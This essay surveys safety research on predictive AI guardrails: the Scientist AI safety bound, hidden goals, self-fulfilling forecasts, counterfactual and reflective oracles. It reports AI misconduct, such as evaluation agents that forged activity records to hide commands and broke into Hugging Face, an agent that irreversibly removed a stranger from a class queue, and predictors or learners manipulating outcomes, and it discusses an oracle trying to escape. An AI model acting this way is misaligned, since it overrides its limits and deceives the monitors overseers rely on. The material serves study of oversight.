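They prove that an exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. Because a partly trained Predictor has skewed errors, it almost certainly lacks this property, so they require the training process to be consequence-invariant instead. They concede that this would be difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

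### The safety bound

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. They then group all possible Predictors into loss bands, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training error. Their theorem is

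P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, before training. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one in a billion random Predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The bound applies at every step of training.

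The proof is short because it only averages over the bands. If training always produced a dangerous Predictor, C_bad would be at least a billion in this example, and the theorem would still hold but would be useless. The theorem's value depends entirely on the reasons for thinking both terms are small.

For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. The Predictor guarding it would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages for each user, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. For C_bad, the reason is consequence-invariance. No training signal points towards the dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental correlation with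 something it does reward.

The argument also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the Predictor towards harm, and that training includes enough questions about harm for errors on them to raise the loss. Finally, it assumes that the guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, even with a perfect Predictor. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the increases added up, the probability would go from 0.1% to 96%.

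The theorem covers only hidden goals or similar coordinated failures in the Predictor itself. It excludes deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor and uncoordinated honest mistakes from too little data or computing power. It also excludes hazards that the data don't reveal, because the definition of "dangerous" relies on the exact posterior and not on what really happens. If the data contain no hint that billing depends on the old records, a Predictor that approves the deletion script counts as safe. The theorem also doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor or the behaviour of several interacting Predictors.

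LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states most of these limits clearly. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may hold for the Predictor, but anyone who sets the guardrail's threshold still has to trade usefulness against safety.

### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

Bengio and colleagues both raise and answer the main objections to their design. A familiar objection is that any capable system will come to seek resources and self-preservation, because these help with almost any aim. Accurate prediction is also an aim, and a system could pursue it by making the world easier to predict.

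Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data are fixed before the Predictor answers anything, so changing the world can't reduce its loss. This seems right about goals that training would reward, but is less convincing about goals that arise as a by-product. To predict human behaviour, the network has to model scheming people, and such a model might come to influence its answers even though nothing rewarded this. The designers answer that such a network would have to err in a coordinated way, which they expect to be very rare, so the objection now depends on how rare such errors are.

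Others may object that a purely predictive system can't compete with agents that search, run code and do experiments. In this design, the scaffold does those things under explicit rules. But Bengio and colleagues defer the design of a tool-using Scientist AI to later work, so its ability to compete is untested.

Earlier research made the opposite assumption, that the predictor already had bad goals. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) considers an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions and whose goal is to escape. It might do so by talking its users into releasing it. One of the paper's designs limits the system to a short list of answers that people have good reason to think are safe. A guardrail that can output only "allow" or "block" is similarly restricted and would have trouble persuading anyone of anything. But "allow" is not a safe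 answer when the action is dangerous, so the guardrail still needs an honest estimate.

### Whether its stated beliefs are its real ones

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system's reports to match its internal model of the world. A guardrail could accurately represent the harm an action would do, yet have learned to report something else, such as what a human reviewer would conclude.

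In their 2024 oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues analyse a version of this. Under one hypothesis, the variable "harm" means that harm occurred, and under another it means that someone recorded harm. As long as the records are correct, both hypotheses predict the same data, so no amount of data will change their relative weights. The log is the data, so if the agent ever hides an outage from it, the data will favour the wrong hypothesis.

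The cautious rule is a partial remedy. With a small enough α, it keeps both hypotheses until the records first fail. If the correct hypothesis counts tampering with the log as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but it may be too late once an attempt has succeeded.

Scientist AI addresses the problem by treating "the reviewer approved the code" and "the code is correct" as separate statements and evaluating the second. The Explainer must also state the reasons for an answer in plain language. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise giving a statement a distorted hidden meaning, because the statement would then fit badly with the paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradicting claims in the data.

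This should work well where the data contain independent checks on the facts. It is weaker for faults that no reviewer or measurement catches, because "the code is correct" and "a careful reviewer would find no fault" then explain the records equally well. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about agents that learn to predict their evaluator concerns the same ambiguity. The Predictor's objective doesn't simply reward agreement with an evaluator, but its designers have not shown that it resolves the ambiguity in favour of the facts. They explicitly assume that such statements have their intended meaning in the model, and they propose tests of this, such as comparing the Predictor's answers to "X is true" and "someone said X" on matched pairs.

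They also acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into words. They say their bound doesn't require fully solving this problem, because a Predictor that hid its knowledge well enough to cause serious harm would be one of the rare dangerous ones.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Both of the previous objections rely on R_shell and C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes independent errors, an assumption they offer only as an illustration. Neural networks often repeat the same mistake for a single reason. A Predictor that fails to recognise that flattery can harm a vulnerable person may misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors had this gap, the share of dangerous ones would be near 1%, not 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

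The designers have a more detailed version of the bound that allows for some of this. In it, the share of dangerous Predictors shrinks exponentially with the number of independent ways in which Predictors with the same loss can differ, and that number is enormous. They note that this advantage can collapse if the dangerous errors barely affect the loss. A single blind spot about a rare harm seems to be such an error, and whether training includes enough questions about that harm to expose it is an empirical question.

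The comparison group is also strange. R_shell concerns random networks whose loss happens to be as low as a trained network's. Such networks are so rare that nobody could find one by sampling, and intuitions about typical random networks may not apply to them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting weights and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. They also suggest training an existing language model further with the Scientist AI objective and contextualised data, then checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This second experiment would need fewer resources, but its result would be weak evidence about a Predictor trained from random weights, because a language model has already learned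 to imitate people.

### Guarding an agent that looks for gaps

LawZero intends the Predictor to monitor other companies' most advanced systems, which would test parts of the design that the theorem does not cover. An agent that proposes thousands of actions can learn which ones the guardrail allows. In their oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The agent could exploit ordinary errors in the estimate even if the Predictor had no hidden goals.

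The guardrail also needs accurate information about what the agent is about to do. Lu and Bengio describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Given the false command, even a perfect world-model would predict the consequences of an action the agent wasn't going to take.

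A second case in the paper shows how much a guardrail's decisions depend on its definition of harm. A man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The man asked it to reverse this, but it couldn't. A guardrail that checked only for security breaches or physical danger might have let the action through. One that counted any loss to a third party as harm would have stopped it, but would also stop many ordinary bookings, since taking the last place in a class is a loss to whoever wanted it next.

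Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one control among several. Their architecture also limits the agent's permissions and tools, independently verifies the target of an action, and sends some decisions to people. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of its actions.

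## When a predictor's own output is one of the causes

A predictive system's outputs, such as a risk forecast, a guardrail's verdict or a chatbot's reply, are events in the world it predicts. People act on them, and the system may later receive them as input. A system that treats its outputs as ordinary evidence can draw false conclusions about things the outputs never affected. Even a system that avoids this mistake may face a question that accuracy alone can't settle, because each of several answers would come true if announced.

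### Mistaking a choice for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. A model learns from recordings of experts who know where the prize is and always open that box, but the recordings don't show what the experts knew. The model can still predict the rest of a recording well. If an expert opens the left box, the model correctly infers that the prize is there.

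Now the model plays the game itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks the left box at random. If it conditions on this choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | chose left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The zero is there because no expert ever opened the left box when the prize was in the other one. The model is now certain of winning, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder, because it determined both what the experts chose and what they found. But it had no influence on the model's random pick. Treating the pick as an intervention cuts that arrow:

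P(prize left | do(left)) = P(prize left) = ½

The model can't learn anything from having made the choice, but it can still learn from the result. If it finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in the other box.

The same error can arise with the release agent's log. Suppose the company trains a new agent to imitate the old one, but the new agent can't see which releases are risky. When it skips the tests, the chance that the release is risky is still 30%. If it conditions on its own choice, it will put that chance at 5%, the figure for untested releases in the log, and might decide that nobody needs to be on call. Asking it to act as the old agent did when there was no outage would make matters worse. It would test less often, because the old agent tested 41% of all releases but only 39% of those without an outage.

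Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model that imitates an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that conditions on its own choices therefore multiplies the odds that a machine is the best one by 6 whenever it plays that machine. A loss divides those odds by only 3, so playing a machine and losing still doubles them. In three runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on the best machine once and on worse ones twice. Over the last five rounds of each of its three runs, a model that treated its choices as interventions played the best machine 14 times out of 15. Three runs are little evidence, but the doubling after a loss explains why the first model can get stuck on a worse machine.

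A language model's own words are actions too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer asks once more, because it takes its own earlier statement as evidence about the menu. If developers add such text to the next model's training data, they reinforce the error. The effect is small when the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts, and it disappears if the system can see everything that the experts it learned to imitate saw.

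In 2021 Ortega and colleagues proposed training the model alongside an expert who knows the hidden facts. The model acts, the expert then reveals the ideal action, and training rewards the model for having given that action a high probability. This doesn't work with recordings alone, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. More recordings don't help, because the same hidden facts confound all of them. Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

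The correction also requires knowing which way the causation runs. If a host waited for the model's choice and then put the prize in that box, do(left) would guarantee that the prize was in the left box. Announced forecasts often affect what they predict in a similar way, because people respond to them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate about such forecasts back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could predict social events. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They and Herbert Simon found an answer, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell in their survey *Performative Prediction* (2023). Let R(q) be the probability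 of the event after someone announces the forecast q. The announced forecast is correct if

q = R(q)

A solution to this equation is a fixed point of R, or a self-consistent forecast. At least one exists whenever R is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. R(q) can't be below q at q = 0 or above q at q = 1, so if R is continuous, the two must be equal at some q from 0 to 1.

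Suppose an AI system forecasts the risk of an incident during a company's next release, and the staff take more care the higher the forecast is:

R(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q

If nobody read the forecast, the risk would be 60%, but announcing 60% lowers it to 30%. The self-consistent forecast is 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Developers usually retrain a model on newer data when its forecasts go wrong. Here, retraining would take the forecast from 60% to 30%, then to 45%, 37.5% and so on towards 40%, where further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model at that point performatively stable. But if each extra point of announced risk lowered the true risk by more than a point, the forecasts would swing further from 40% each time.

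A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the outcomes that follow its own forecasts. It can differ from a model whose forecasts match the resulting risk. Suppose the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. The forecast of 40% matches the resulting risk and has an expected error of 0.24, but a forecast of 42.5% has an expected error of about 0.239. The second forecast is wrong, because it brings the risk down to 38.75%. But outcomes are easier to predict when the risk is further from 50%, and this reduces the expected error slightly more than the wrong forecast increases it.

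The difference is tiny here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) says that most later research has focused on stability and that optimality requires much stricter conditions. Stability also seems the better aim for an overseer, who wants a forecast they can believe.

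Sometimes no announced forecast can be correct. Suppose the risk is 60%, and bringing in extra reviewers would lower it to 20%. If the staff bring them in only when the forecast is 40% or higher, any forecast below 40% is too low, and any other forecast is too high.

### Several forecasts that would each come true

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the release depends on a few experienced engineers, who will ask for a transfer if the forecast risk is 30% or higher. The actual risk is 10% if they stay and 60% if they leave. The system would therefore be right whether it announced 10% or 60%.

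A score based on outcomes rewards these two answers differently, because it favours whichever outcome is more certain, whether or not anyone wants it. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 10% and 0.24 for 60%. If developers train or select a predictor for its accuracy on real outcomes, it gains by announcing 10%, which happens to suit the company. But if losing the engineers made an incident 95% likely, announcing 95% would have an expected error of only 0.0475, and the predictor would gain by driving the engineers away.

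Bengio and colleagues give the extreme example of a marker that moves along a number line. The marker moves right with whatever probability the system announces, as long as that lies between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system that always announced 75% and one that always announced 25% would both be perfectly calibrated, but over 100 steps the first would move the marker an average of 50 places to the right and the second an average of 50 places to the left.

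### Hidden incentives to make the world predictable

Whether a learner exploits such opportunities depends on how it is trained. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they will later predict. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it.

In their first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to make the next round easier to predict. Ordinary training, which adjusts the predictions to reduce the current error, almost never led to this strategy.

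Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. It regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies the learners' settings. With large populations, the learners often made the deliberately bad prediction, although the measure of success had not changed.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by one point. Training counted only the current round's reward, so the agent was supposed to defect, and under the basic method it did. With population-based training, it often cooperated.

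Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward of each action, also failed this test, even without selection among learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its averages credit the current move with a reward that the previous move earned. This is close to the mistake in the box game, because the agent's action carries information about a hidden state and the estimate conditions on the action when it should treat the action as an intervention.

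They also simulated a news service in which showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who don't like what they see use the service less. By design, every recommender changed its users' interests to some extent. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with population-based training changed their users more, but only above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive.

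The proposed fix, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so if one learner makes the next round easier, another learner benefits. Context swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings with small populations. It did not work in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the loopholes into these toy environments, but their experiments show that a learner can be safe under one training method and unsafe under another, even when the measure of success is the same. MONA trains agents without regard to later rewards, but the protection this gives might be lost if a company trained many such agents and kept the ones with the best results over several months. LawZero's rule against choosing between versions of its Predictor by their results in the world would prevent this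 kind of selection if developers followed it.

### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

One way to remove the incentive is to score only the forecasts that nobody reads. In their 2017 paper on oracles, Armstrong and O'Rorke call this design a counterfactual oracle.

1. The system answers a question, and a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasures are rare.
2. If the draw erases the answer, nobody sees it. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy.
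3. Otherwise, the system gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The system can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer, so its best strategy is to forecast what would happen if no one read it. It gains nothing by manipulating people, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. For example, it forecast a profit of 6 for a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which would have matched the profit that followed it, was 10.5.

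In the incident example, this oracle would announce 60%, and the risk would fall to 30%. That may be what a warning should do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Everyone can then get a forecast, but the system no longer learns from real cases in which nobody read one.

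Heitzig objects that the premise of a counterfactual question is false as soon as someone reads the answer. A manager who took 60% as the remaining risk might cancel a release whose risk had already fallen to 30%. This objection is strongest when the reader has another decision to make after others have responded to the forecast, and it matters less if the reader understands 60% as the risk without extra precautions. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the two risks by writing do(D=0) for a world without the forecasting system and do(D=1) for a world with it. The difference between them is the effect of deployment. In the incident example, deploying a system that announces 40% lowers the risk by 20 points.

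The design also limits what people can ask. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if someone tries the treatment in the cases where the oracle's answer is erased. People also mustn't ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer.

Some questions need no erasures because their best answer is the same whether or not the system answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke call these questions "top answer preserving". "Which of these five releases is most likely to fail?" isn't one of them if the staff will fix whichever release the system names.

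### Asking about each possible answer

LawZero's Scientist AI takes a different approach, described by Fornasiere and colleagues. During training, developers ask the Predictor how likely an event would be if it output q, for various values of q, regardless of what it would really output. The answer to each question is P(event | do(output = q)), which is R(q). Setting the output this way may change the Predictor's forecasts of later events but not its beliefs about the past, which rules out the self-delusion in the box game. Each question has only one answer, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose among several, and it doesn't have to work out in advance what it will say.

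The scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, then searches for a forecast that satisfies q = R(q). If there are several, Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to satisfying the equation.

Under this last rule, a small difference in forecast error can have a large effect on the risk. If the staff bring in reviewers only when the forecast is at least 40%, a forecast of 40% leaves the risk at 20% and misses by 20 points, while a forecast of 39% leaves the risk at 60% and misses by 21 points. The rule therefore selects 40%. But if the reviewers were slightly more effective and lowered the risk to 18%, the rule would select a forecast just below 40%, so the staff would not bring them in and the risk would stay at 60%.

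Reasonable criteria can also lead to different forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing in a way that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to 50%, the system in the example of the experienced engineers will announce 60%, and the engineers will leave. If the system instead picks the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, it will announce 10%, and they will stay.

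For safety forecasts, the second criterion seems clearly better. Under it, the system steers events on purpose, but does so openly, in code that people can read and change. The criterion is harder to apply to elections or share prices, where people disagree about which outcome is harmful.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any choice between self-consistent forecasts. He proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule that leaves it no choice. He does not try to stop the answer from influencing people, since they ask for forecasts in order to act on them.

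His example is a founder who asks a system how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. If the system announces 10%, 80% or 90%, that figure becomes the actual probability, although 80% is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead away from it. If the system gives no answer, the probability is 40%.

An obvious requirement is that the probability after announcing a set should lie in that set. But the set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%, so someone still has to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% always meets it and says nothing. Heitzig therefore uses a stronger condition:

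C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the probability that results if people receive the set C′ as the answer. The founder might narrow the reported set C to a subset and act on that. The condition requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result. The empty set is also a subset of C and stands for giving no answer, so C always includes the probability that results when no forecast is given.

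To find such a set, the system starts with the empty set and adds the probability that results from giving no answer. It then adds the results of announcing each part of the set it has so far, and repeats. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set meeting the condition exists, and Heitzig wants the system to report that set. The process may never finish, so he also gives a version that rounds outwards to a fixed grid and always stops.

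For the start-up, Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the middle of the reported range, but that ambiguity pulls the result back towards 40%. The smallest set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because the starting point of 40% is below the precarious 80%, and repeated forecasts from there fall towards 10%. An alternative rule includes every self-consistent forecast and gives a range of 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. The founder would not see the possibility of success in the narrower range, and she would learn very little from the wider one.

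He also considers allowing only intervals as answers. Suppose the outcome changes smoothly and never falls when the forecast rises, and giving a range never produces an outcome outside those that the individual forecasts in it would produce. The answer then runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating would reach. If ambiguity didn't affect the founder, the answer in her case would be 10% to 40%.

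Heitzig's rule can lose a lot of precision even when only one forecast is self-consistent and the predictor therefore has no choice to remove. In the first incident example, that forecast is 40%. But if the staff react to the middle of an announced interval, the rule gives 30% to 60%. The upper end is the risk when nobody gets a forecast, and the lower end is the risk after an announcement of 60%. Announcing the whole interval produces a risk of 37.5%, which lies inside it, but a forecast of 40% would have been correct and more useful. The rule guarantees a single number only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

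In the example of the experienced engineers, the smallest set is a single number, but which number depends on what they would do without a forecast. If they would stay, the system announces 10%, and if they would leave, it announces 60%. Under the alternative rule, restricted to intervals, it announces 10% to 60%. Engineers who react to the middle of that interval, 35%, will leave. So the system no longer chooses the outcome, but the outcome still depends on which rule the designers choose.

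Heitzig suggests combining his method with LawZero's design. The Predictor would estimate the result of each hypothetical announcement, and the scaffold would compute the set. A guardrail could then allow an action, block it or pass the decision to a person, depending on the upper end of the interval for harm. This would make the guardrail more cautious when the harm depends on how people respond to its estimate, but wide intervals could send a large share of decisions to people.

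### Learning how people respond

LawZero's design and Heitzig's both require knowing R, even for forecasts the system never announces. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem, and Heitzig says much the same about his own proposal. This is difficult because each occasion shows the result of only one announcement.

Suppose the system has always announced 40%, and incidents have followed 40% of the time. This record is consistent with staff who respond as in the first example, with staff who ignore the forecasts, and with a company in which any forecast would come true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be refuted by the data it produces. For the same reason, we can't learn from those data what would have happened after a different forecast.

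An experiment could distinguish the three possibilities. The company could announce 30% or 50% according to a coin flip and compare the results.

| How people respond | Risk after announcing 30% | Risk after announcing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecasts make them more careful | 45% | 35% |
| They ignore forecasts | 40% | 40% |
| Every forecast fulfils itself | 30% | 50% |

But the company would be announcing figures it expected to be wrong, and staff who found out might stop trusting the forecasts. Occasionally withholding the forecast, as a counterfactual oracle does, is more honest. This shows what happens when no forecast is announced, but not how people would respond to a different forecast.

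Ordinary records are a poor substitute for such experiments. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which a model predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients. These patients had done better because they were receiving more aggressive care, so a hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the forecast would have endangered them.

Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the Predictor's training data. That would teach it that announcing a forecast can affect the outcome, but it would still have to work out how a particular group would react to a forecast they had never received.

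## World-models that must contain the system that holds them

A forecaster has to learn how people respond to its forecasts. When an agent forecasts its own actions, it may respond to the forecast, and if it always does the opposite of what it forecasts, no definite forecast can be right. Work on this problem mostly concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and it shows which kinds of self-prediction are impossible for any system.

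### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that most theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is not part of the game. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and is smaller than that world. An agent with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states. If its world consisted of that memory and a single light switch, the world would have 2ⁿ⁺¹ states, so the agent could not represent each one separately.

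The agent can still hold a complete description of its world if the description is short. A program can contain its own source code, and an agent could in principle know its code, the laws of physics and the starting conditions. But it could not work out all their consequences. To simulate the world in full before acting, it would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and so on without end. Demski and Garrabrant use the term logical uncertainty for uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows.

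This affects learning because many guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. An agent that can't hold a true hypothesis may still predict almost as well as the best hypothesis it has. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and it may get the causal structure wrong. The agent could then predict well but misjudge the effects of its own actions, like a system that had learned only the two-column release log.

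### Doing the opposite of a prediction

Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately choose a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

The release agent would be in this position if, before each release, it consulted a prediction of whether it would run the tests and then did the opposite. More computing power wouldn't make the prediction correct, because the agent would act against either answer.

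The contradiction disappears if the prediction can be random. Let x be the probability that the agent predicts it will test. Since it does the opposite of what it predicts, it tests with probability 1 − x. The prediction must be "test" whenever testing is more likely than not, and "skip" whenever it is less likely.

- If 1 − x is above ½, the prediction must always be "test". Then x = 1 and the agent never tests, which is a contradiction.
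- If 1 − x is below ½, the prediction must always be "skip". Then x = 0 and the agent always tests, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly ½, either prediction is allowed, and x = ½ is consistent.

So the agent tests half the time, and the only correct probability it can assign to testing is one half. That value comes from the threshold in the agent's question. If the agent instead asked whether its chance of testing was above 30%, and tested only when the answer was no, its chance of testing would have to be exactly 30%.

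A random choice at the threshold would also make a correct forecast possible in the earlier example, where no public forecast could be correct. The risk was 60% without extra reviewers and 20% with them, and the staff brought them in whenever the forecast was at least 40%. If the staff instead tossed a coin when the forecast was exactly 40%, the risk would be 40%, as forecast.

### Reflective oracles

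In the theory of computation, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer in general, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle doesn't solve the self-prediction problem, because a machine that has one can predict ordinary programs but not other machines with the same oracle. A machine with a stronger oracle can predict those machines, but not others with that stronger oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the same gap reappears however strong the oracle is.

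Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use it. Each question names a machine M and a threshold p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For any machine that always finishes and returns 0 or 1, the rules are:

P(M returns 1) > p: the answer is always yes

P(M returns 1) < p: the answer is always no

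P(M returns 1) = p: the answer may be random

The third rule makes the oracle possible. Without it, a machine could ask what it will do and then do the opposite, as the release agent did. The machine can't get around the rule by asking 101 times and going against the majority, because each answer is a fresh random draw and the majority would be as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can obey these rules for every such machine and threshold. For suitable finite sets of questions, they also show how to construct the answers from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Conversely, agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best action always play a Nash equilibrium. For example, if the release agent skips the tests on one of two releases and the overseer has time to inspect only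 one, each must choose at random with equal odds, and neither can predict the other's choice better than chance.

The existence proof doesn't provide a program for the oracle, and no program can replace it. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of a "yes" to any question, to within 10 percentage points. A machine could run the program on the question "Do I return 1 with probability greater than ½?" and return 0 if the result was above 50%, and 1 otherwise. If the machine returned 0, the true probability of a "yes" would be zero, and the result would be more than 50 points too high. If it returned 1, the true probability would be 100%, and the result would be at least 50 points too low. This argument doesn't apply to the oracle, because a machine can only sample the oracle's answers, not read their probabilities.

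The closest a program can come to computing a reflective oracle is to keep approximating it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use an earlier proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that get arbitrarily close to such an oracle's answer probabilities, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

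### Universal agents that predict themselves

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical model of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. It gives every such environment some prior weight, giving more to those that shorter programs can describe, and plans actions to maximize expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI.

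An obvious remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that this can fail even in a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. But Wyeth and Hutter chose those sequences to cause this failure, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

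Reflective oracles avoid the failure by letting the agent's hypotheses include machines like the agent. Kusum applies this to a predictor that can work out only part of what it sees, for example that every second digit repeats the one before. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies this rule to every second digit and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. With a reflective oracle, the predictor already considers that hypothesis. Its total error, in bits, can therefore exceed the hypothesis's by at most the length of the shortest program for the rule, plus a constant. So the predictor must eventually learn the rule, however erratic the other digits are.

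Agents that learn about each other have a similar problem. Each must give some initial weight to the strategy the other follows, a condition called a grain of truth. Adding the missing strategy to an agent's hypotheses doesn't solve this, because it changes that agent's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, and the other agent may not have considered the new strategy (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to define a set of strategies that includes all computable ones and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also prove that suitable learners come to play nearly best responses, even if they start without knowing that other agents exist. The proof assumes that all the agents share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. The assumption is more plausible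 for a single agent that predicts itself.

Meulemans and colleagues propose the Reflective Universal Inductor as an alternative to the reflective oracle, and prove that such an inductor exists. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else and treat each possible action as evidence about the world. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can cooperate, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

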